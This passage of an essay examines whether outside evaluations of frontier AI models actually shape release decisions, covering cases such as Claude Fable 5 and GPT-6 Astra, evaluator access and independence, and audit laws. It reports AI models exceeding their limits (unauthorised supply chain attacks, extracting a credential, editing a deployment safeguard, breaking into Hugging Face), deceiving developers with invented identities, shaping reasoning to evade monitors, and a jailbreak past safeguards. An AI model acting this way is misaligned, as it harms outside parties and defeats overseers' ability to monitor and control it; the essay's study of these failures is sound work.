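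The finding therefore did not prevent the release, but it did affect the form the release took. Anthropic heavily protected the public version and didn't rely on the threshold judgement alone. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. This counts as a restricted release on the scale.

Anthropic was more selective in what it reported about alignment. It said in its launch post that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. It left to the system card the findings that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and that its internal activity suggested it was aware of crossing a line.

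Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended all customers' access to both forms of the model. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic couldn't check everyone's nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the restrictions an escalation in the government's use of export controls on advanced AI.

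The suspension was over cybersecurity, not biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic used its test results to argue against the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying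 that standard across the industry would stop nearly all new models.

Anthropic was openly citing tests to justify keeping a model on sale against a government's wishes. The government didn't lift the controls until 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

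This case supports the critics only if testing helped keep a dangerous model on sale, and nobody has shown that Fable 5 was dangerous to release. Anthropic, which was judging its own product, reported that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the method gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, and the thousands of hours of testing had given a fair picture of the safeguards.

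The episode also complicates Gabriel Alfour's complaint that outside findings can't force a company to act. Amazon's researchers had no power over Anthropic, but once the government knew of their report, it could use a law written for other purposes to get the model withdrawn. Anthropic said it agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also began working with other companies on a common rating for jailbreaks, based on how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Without an agreed rating, the company and the government had disagreed about whether the same finding was trivial.

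### GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorised supply chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that other people's programs depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

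OpenAI knew about the behaviour by the day of the release, because its system card of 3 September included the institute's earlier result of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. It isn't known when OpenAI received the later figures. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, and the two percentages may come from different versions of the test, so the increase doesn't mean the model got worse.

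The comparison with Sol is more important than the exact percentage, because one of OpenAI's main arguments for releasing Astra was that it was better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's system card gave the institute's attack figures for Astra only. Either OpenAI already had the institute's comparison and left out evidence against its own argument, or it made the argument before an outside check was finished.

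OpenAI needed the argument because Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model's written reasoning, and Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When comparing reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about its form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one example, OpenAI told the model not to think about a trivia question in its reasoning, and the model described sunlight on a wooden desk before giving the right answer.

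OpenAI acknowledged this decline and wrote that its alignment tests, in which Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol, "make us confident in still deploying" the model. OpenAI thus used good results on some tests to justify the release despite a bad result on others. The institute later published results that conflicted with OpenAI's on whether Astra stays within its limits. OpenAI said it wouldn't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways of showing that a model is aligned, but it didn't specify the limit.

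Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI's largest comparison used ordinary coding work, while the institute gave the model very hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. A model might behave better from day to day and worse when it is stuck. Astra also asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It sometimes took an automated reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

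Astra's ordinary work also had faults. In one of the past coding tasks that OpenAI simulated, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it edited a safeguard that kept unreviewed code out of a live product.

People who read only the launch announcement would have missed most of this. Gooding pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the announcement said Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had, but left out the institute's findings. OpenAI had published those findings in the system card, so it wasn't hiding them. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other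 settings.

OpenAI had also restricted what Astra would do for most customers, and the institute accepted that the standard safeguards are designed to block these attacks. OpenAI monitors the model whenever customers use it with tools. But Gooding noted that the monitoring doesn't necessarily stop an action before it happens, and the institute warned that such protections could become less reliable as models improve.

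OpenAI released Astra despite the institute's finding and used its own better results to justify the release. The critics would still have to show that OpenAI would have held Astra back without those results. The company's wording suggests that it would at least have been less comfortable going ahead.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and two weeks later the UK institute published another alarming result. The institute had spent five months building a well-defended simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

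A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The original Astra succeeded in every run it completed, though a typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI had therefore been selling a model with this underlying ability since September.

The institute advised caution because the models had no safeguards on, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI told reporters that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections.

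Probably no result on this test could have stopped the release, because OpenAI had already placed the first Astra in its highest category for cybersecurity and sold it with safeguards. Once a company has done that, a newer model that is even better at hacking has no higher threshold to cross. Evidence of greater hacking ability can only strengthen the case for better safeguards, and the company decides how good those have to be.

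The finding was still useful outside OpenAI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences and to treat assessments of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Early funders had hoped evaluations would give this kind of warning, though it would have helped defenders more before the model went on sale.

### Harm before any release decision

A test that decides whether a model gets released can't prevent harm that the model does during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, before there was any release to approve or block. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions that month during cybersecurity exercises that the UK institute ran with live internet access. The institute hadn't told the agents clearly how they could use the internet. Claude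 models also got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's own evaluations, because somebody had left a test environment connected to the internet by mistake. The worked example left out the risk of such accidents, which grows as testers work harder to bring out dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. Giving up testing wouldn't remove the danger, since training and staff use can expose outsiders to the same models. OpenAI now makes its Astra models pass alignment tests before most of its staff can use them as coding agents. This moves the decision earlier, but OpenAI still needs a secure place to run the tests.

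### What public cases can show

The public learned about these releases because employees talked to a newspaper about GPT-4o, users noticed the flattery, the government acted against Fable 5, and OpenAI published the UK institute's findings about Astra. If a company released a model with a subtle fault and nobody complained, outsiders would probably never hear that a tester had objected. They would also rarely hear about a model that a company quietly repaired or abandoned.

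Counting the known cases is therefore a bad way to estimate how often developers act on bad results. Suppose testers report 100 serious problems. If developers act on 10 and publicise 8 of those, and 8 of the 90 they ignore leak out, the public sees eight good decisions and eight bad ones. The public would see the same if developers acted on 80 but mentioned only 8, because most repairs aren't news, and 8 of the 20 they ignored leaked out. Yet developers act on bad results eight times as often in the second case.

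Companies that disclose little also look better in this record. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in most of these cases partly because they publish long system cards and sometimes explain their mistakes. Critics would have much less to quote from a developer that published nothing, though it might be behaving worse.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers sometimes act on bad results, and the April 2025 update shows that good scores can lead a company to dismiss a correct warning. Measuring how often either happens would require a list of every model that a company considered releasing, with the test results it had at the time and what it decided. Companies have good commercial reasons not to publish such a list, but an outside evaluator with enough access could compile one and publish only the totals.

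## Whether outside evaluators lend credibility they cannot back

An outside evaluator could count how often developers act on bad test results only if they let it see unreleased models and internal decisions. The public could trust the count only if the evaluator was free to publish unflattering results. Developers control the access and have a large say over publication, and they also cite outside tests as a reason people should trust them. The critics' fourth premise is that people accept a release more readily when somebody has tested the model. This is most worrying when the tester saw too little to justify people's confidence.

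### How developers cite outside tests

OpenAI has said that it wants outside tests to increase trust. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it wrote that these tests "help validate safety claims" and that it invited experts in "to foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". In its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it described the work of the British and American institutes, and of private testers such as METR and Apollo, as extra "validation" on the most important risks. It gave the o3 system card as an example of where it reports their findings.

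Validation can mean several things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of outside assessment, called confirmation, in which the assessor examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions are well supported. An evaluator that spends two weeks running its own tasks on a model hasn't checked the developer's tests. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 5.5 made the difference easy to miss by mentioning METR's test right before the company's own alignment audit.

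System cards tend to give more detail than announcements. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, included the UK AI Security Institute's findings, while the launch announcement left them out. Someone who reads only announcements may learn who tested a model but not what the testers found.

### Whether outside tests increase trust

There doesn't seem to be a published survey or experiment on whether outside testing makes people more willing to accept the release of a frontier model. Researchers could run one fairly easily by showing people a company's announcement and asking whether it should release the model. One group would read the announcement alone, a second would read it with a sentence naming an outside evaluator, and a third would also read the evaluator's account of what it couldn't check. If the third group was as reassured as the second, evaluators couldn't prevent false confidence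 just by stating their limits.

Without such an experiment, the evidence comes from how particular audiences have behaved, and it is mixed. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 even though Anthropic could cite thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the government. Reporters weren't easily reassured either. When OpenAI announced new outside assessors that November, coverage in Mother Jones and in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) focused on how little the assessors would be able to see.

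National politics provides more evidence for the critics' view. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that AI companies, experts and the Trump administration have promoted outside evaluation as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down. According to CNBC (2026), President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let it continue, while his voluntary accord encouraged them to use outside auditors. Evaluation is serving here as an alternative to regulation, which is what Gabriel Alfour fears.

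But Trump was unwilling to impede the industry in any case. His administration was unlikely to have stopped an untested model, so evaluators probably didn't prevent a restriction. The premise would matter more under an undecided government.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Developers choose which models outsiders may test, when, and on what terms. In an 80,000 Hours interview that Alfour quotes, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said she wouldn't describe METR's work up to then as "meaningful oversight". METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement and had no formal permission to alert anyone if it found something concerning. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* also describes the early tests as informal pilots. It quotes a warning that no one could reliably judge GPT-4's risky abilities until its evaluators had tested the final version and done their own further training of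 it.

Evaluators have since gained more access. OpenAI gave them early versions of GPT-5 as well as the final launch candidates. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could read the model's full written reasoning and use a "railfree" version. OpenAI also updated its answers to a risk questionnaire for the test.

Evaluators with the most access to a model are often the least free to publish. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that evaluators who independently tested GPT-5 after its public release could publish without OpenAI's permission, but those who had tested it before release needed approval, to protect confidential information. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. Lawyers can reasonably check a report for secrets, but a communications department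 also protects the company's image. Nothing in the note suggests that OpenAI changed METR's findings, but readers cannot check whether it did.

In a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors the company's own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA reported that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators weren't free to disclose what it had removed.

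That pilot probably improved OpenAI's monitoring, so it was worth doing, but it did much less to help outsiders judge how good the monitoring was.

The worked example can show how much limited access matters. There, passing a test that caught 80% of dangerous models cut a model's chance of being dangerous from 10% to about 2.2%. Now suppose an outside evaluator is equally skilled but can examine only a quarter of the places where a fault might be, such as one of four training runs. It catches 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of dangerous models. After a clean report, the chance of danger is

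(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%.

This is only slightly better than before the evaluation, and well above the 4.8% at which releasing the model stopped being a good bet. The evaluator would have to see about 69% of the places before a clean report could justify a release. If the company chose which quarter to show, the report might be worth even less. A reader who hears only that independent experts found nothing may assume the risk is near 2.2%, and the evaluator can't correct that assumption just by testing its part competently and reporting the results honestly.

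### Who pays

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Donors fund it instead. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, CNBC reported, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Commitments can cover several years, so METR's annual income may not have risen fivefold. The money still makes METR much less likely to need a developer as a customer. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and remains far smaller than the companies it examines.

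Evaluators that don't need a company's money still need its permission to test its models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true independence requires more than not getting paid. He asked whether an auditor that published an unfavourable report would lose business. A nonprofit could lose its access to models in the same way. Alfour says insiders have told him that they can't criticise AI companies in public for this reason, but he doesn't name these insiders, so it is hard to tell how widespread the fear is.

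The public record suggests that evaluators can report some bad news about a company and keep working with it. METR and Redwood announced the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026, and OpenAI signed another agreement with METR the next month. But the public record doesn't include anything evaluators decided not to say.

Anthropic chose to pay for part of its own outside evaluation. In September it announced that staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Accenture was already a business partner, so it had reasons beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It was also talking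 to METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own money.

Alfour complains that evaluators spend charitable and public money testing rich companies' products for free. It does seem odd for charities to subsidise companies that could easily afford the tests. But if donors withdrew, developers would still want outside testers to cite and would hire them, as Anthropic hired Accenture. Alfour could reply that a paid consultant's report would impress fewer people than one by METR, and so create less false confidence. But the loss of donors' money might also leave fewer people able to find flaws like the ones in OpenAI's monitoring.

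Other arrangements could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator should rely on a single indispensable funder, and that companies should hold no seats on an evaluator's board. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license evaluators. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and begin "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in their favour.

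Fathom helped draft part of a bill in Congress that would introduce such licences. In September, California's governor signed two bills on the subject, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. A licence would help with competence, but a company that could choose among licensed evaluators might still pick the most lenient one.

### Shared careers

Alfour also objects that evaluators and developers come from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The UK institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, an interpretability company. He thinks people with the same background will worry about the same failures, want their findings to seem reasonable to friends at the companies, and avoid criticism that could hurt their chances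 of a job there. He says he isn't questioning any individual's independence.

One commenter on his essay replied that financial regulators have the same problem. They hire from Wall Street because few other people understand it, and expertise in AI is also rare. The commenter thought it fairer to criticise evaluators for particular decisions than to infer bad behaviour from who they know, and considered the fear of losing access a much better criticism.

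The commenter is right that an evaluator without former industry staff would probably be worse at its job. But that justifies only hiring them, and evaluators could still limit which jobs their staff take next. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes its arrangements with outside assessors, includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. Such rules can reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they don't address shared blind spots. Fixing those would require evaluators from other backgrounds, or enough published detail for other people to notice what the evaluators had missed.

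### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of what outsiders can do once a company lets them in. OpenAI admitted two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that they first had two days on site and were invited back twice, for six days in total. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

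The three investigators had far too much to read. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack, according to a summary by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. Working eight hours a day for six days, the investigators would have had about seven seconds for each item. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged in their report that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the output of the agents they used was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

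Mother Jones called the inquiry "not exactly a complete study", which is fair. But the details of the attack alarmed the public rather than reassuring it, and the outside investigators disclosed the weaknesses in their own work. The inquiry also increased the pressure on developers to give evaluators more time and better access.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators. Neither company had settled what that would mean in practice. Later that month Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles included time to fix the problems found before publication.

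Evaluators explained what they wanted too. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argued that a developer should be able to make four claims about its models:

1. Training didn't reward them for subverting the developer's controls.
2. Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
3. They never tried it while the company's own staff were using them.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

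An outsider who only queries a finished model can't check most of this. Checking it would require training records and logs of internal use, and Apollo asked for deep and persistent access. In October METR published its own proposals, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. One part explains how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and how to assess whether training might hide evidence of worse misbehaviour. According to Mother Jones, METR said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

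Before OpenAI had announced any embedded evaluators, it dismissed three safety employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding evaluators.

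Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared. The accounts may describe the same events, if the information OpenAI accused them of mishandling went to evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, such fear would hamper an embedded evaluator, which depends on employees to mention problems it wouldn't have known to ask about.

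### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave.

| Assessor | What it examines | Publication | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Two reports, with possible redactions | OpenAI chooses which staff it may question |
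| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Findings, after redaction | A single training run |
| Transluce, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report, with possible redactions | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons and findings as the work progresses | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

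These are serious subjects, and Apollo's assignment closely follows the four claims it set out in October. But the assessors have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

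METR's first assessment is also narrower than METR wanted. It is limited to the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and see earlier versions of the model, records of what the model did, and reports from OpenAI's monitors. The two organizations have agreed only provisionally on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

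Goodfire's role is harder to call independent. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, and it will help them debug training runs. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's research could make OpenAI's models safer, but that is a different job from telling the public whether OpenAI's claims about them are true.

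OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may question, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. If an approved engineer mentioned, for example, that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

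AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside one developer could carry its secrets to another, and METR and Apollo have both tested models for Anthropic as well as OpenAI. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected the relationships to deepen. These are good reasons for OpenAI to control how its secrets leave the company, but they explain less well why an employee with a safety concern can't speak to an assessor in confidence.

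### Accepting limited access or refusing it

Apollo and Transluce accepted these terms but stated their limits, and both see the pilots as a first step. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) called Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

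This is an improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. A secret refusal doesn't hurt a company's reputation, so the company can refuse whenever a request is inconvenient. If the evaluator can announce refusals, each one makes the company look bad, which gives it a reason to refuse only when it really needs to protect the information. Readers will then know that something is missing, though they still won't be able to tell whether it is a trade secret or an embarrassing fact.

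Bad news can also reach people with authority over OpenAI even if the public never sees it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain to the committee about access or redactions. How much this helps depends on whether the committee acts.

The case for refusing limited access is that accepting it lets OpenAI claim to have kept a promise it hasn't kept. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but he noticed that the company presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The first agreements may also shape later ones. OpenAI said it was publishing its protocols partly to advance discussion of norms,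 and other developers would welcome a norm that limits evaluators to approved employees and gives them no access to Slack.

Evaluators have some bargaining power, because few organisations are both skilled and widely trusted. If METR, Apollo and Transluce had all refused, OpenAI would have had trouble naming anyone equally credible. If only one had refused, it would have achieved much less, since OpenAI could have announced the other two. OpenAI could also have responded to a joint refusal by hiring a consulting company, which might have accepted worse terms and disclosed less about them.

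Accepting therefore seems reasonable for a first pilot, provided the evaluators are prepared to leave if the access doesn't improve. Leaving will be harder once they have hired staff for the work and OpenAI has begun citing them in its announcements. They could make their threat to leave more believable by saying now what access they would need to continue.

Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator could fulfil its agreement without finding out whether a bad result had ever changed a release. Transluce may come closer to finding this out in a second assessment, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks. OpenAI has said it intends to provide information on how test results inform its release decisions, but it and Transluce have not yet finalised the details.

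## When testing becomes a compliance ritual

A common charge against AI evaluations is that they have become a formality, which developers run to satisfy outsiders while deciding about the release on other grounds. Transluce could help settle this charge if it learns how OpenAI uses its test results.

A test is a ritual only if it meets both conditions. If a company tests a model only because a regulator insists, but would still cancel the release if the model failed, the test isn't a ritual. Neither is a sincere test followed by a bad decision. The user trial of OpenAI's flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o was misleading, but it wasn't a ritual, because OpenAI relied on it when it decided to release the update. The safety testing for the original launch of GPT-4o looks more like a ritual, if OpenAI really did invite staff to the launch party before the testing began.

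Like the ignored test in the earlier worked example, a test run as a ritual can't improve the release decision, and it does harm if someone would have stopped the release without it. Other people may still learn from the results, as British organisations did when the UK institute showed how well GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a network.

### How procedures drift away from the work

Sociologists described this pattern long before anyone tested language models. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt formal programmes and procedures because society expects them to, and not only to coordinate complicated work, as the usual theory held. They wanted to explain why modern organisations have so many procedures when researchers kept finding that people broke the rules and inspections were too vague to control anything. An organisation that uses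 an accepted method of accounting or choosing staff looks rational and modern, and is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the method works.

Following such procedures closely can get in the way of the work. Organisations therefore tend to keep the procedure but let daily work diverge from it, which sociologists call decoupling. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* also describes how a practice becomes more firmly established as more organisations conform to it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. That speed could mean they thought the idea was good, or that they noticed a serious AI company was now expected to have one.

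Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations with such a gap avoid close inspection and rely on everyone's good faith. More inspection may not help, because inspection can become a ceremony too, as Power (1999) argues in *The Audit Society*. He traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability, and argues that people expect more of audits than auditors can deliver. Organisations respond by making their work easy to audit, and auditors end up checking internal control systems. Suppose an AI company logs every safety test and an auditor confirms that the log is complete. The audit would reassure everyone even though nobody had asked whether the tests could detect a dangerous model.

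Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how courts can make the problem worse. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do about it. Employers wrote policies and set up complaint procedures. Edelman found that judges increasingly took their existence as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, often without looking closely at whether the measures worked. Companies in effect helped write the standard that courts applied to them.

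Something similar could happen with AI tests. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a new Connecticut law lets evidence of anti-bias testing count when somebody accuses an employer of discrimination, although using an automated tool is not itself a defence. The law will encourage employers to fix their tools if judges ask what they did about the results, but only to run a test and file the results if judges just ask whether they tested.

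These theories come from organisations that have little in common with a frontier AI developer. They explain how a ritual could arise at such a company, but they don't show that one has.

### The uses of a test result

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies use evaluations as marketing and offer them as a form of governance, while people on both sides of the debate about regulation cite them as evidence. A single biology test could serve all three purposes. The company could use a high score to advertise the model's ability and point to the testing as a sign of responsible management, and a lobbyist could mention the test to a senator who is considering a law.

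Abdu and Jacobs think evaluations borrow their authority from technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization. Standards bodies have rules for voting, handling objections, and representing the groups a standard affects. Other industries usually agree on a standard before testing whether a product meets it, whereas in AI, somebody releases a test and people start treating it as the standard. Since there is little agreement about which test fits which purpose, a company can pick the ones that suit it.

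As one example, Abdu and Jacobs cite Senate subcommittee testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with that of testing cars and aeroplanes, and he asked for funding for measurement research. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation. But Amodei said the money was needed to make a testing and auditing regime effective, which is also consistent with wanting such a regime. Their essay is about how companies and officials talk, and it doesn't measure whether that talk led to less regulation.

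They propose agreeing on standards first and then building the tests, with help from experts in the relevant harm and from the people it would affect. They don't expect this to remove politics from testing, since companies have also bent ordinary standards to serve their own interests.

Leicht fears that people will get used to ignoring alarming results, and he thinks evaluators have put themselves in an awkward position. If their results show that current models are seriously dangerous, they should be demanding that companies stop. But Leicht believes the results only show where the technology is heading, so the releases are acceptable for now and the dramatic publicity is a mistake. He even suggests that spreading evaluations more widely, before anyone is required to act on them, might make things worse.

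Some invented numbers show how trust could wear away. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 50% chance that evaluators' alarms pick out models that are dangerous now. If they do, each release after an alarm has a 20% chance of causing visible harm, and if they don't, it has none. After five uneventful releases, the lawmaker's confidence should fall to

(0.5 × 0.8⁵) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 25%.

The lawmaker is being reasonable. But if the evaluators had said at the start that their findings were about future models, everyone would have expected five quiet releases and had no reason to trust the evaluators less. Leicht therefore wants each result to come with a clear statement of whether it concerns the model or the trend. He adds that someone other than the evaluators could make that statement, since they are reluctant to go beyond reporting what they observed.

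OpenAI has since cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its test results, so developers haven't become completely used to ignoring them.

### An audit law in New York

New York City has already tried making companies test AI systems and publish the results. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

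The auditor's main figure is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the audit but sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance says that employers don't have to act on the results, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out.

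*Null Compliance* (2024) describes what employers did in the first few months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites and job listings as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, or might have decided that its recruiters have the final say. The researchers call this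 "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing business told interviewers for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers had a financial reason not to publish bad results, because the fine for withholding an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on those results could cost much more.

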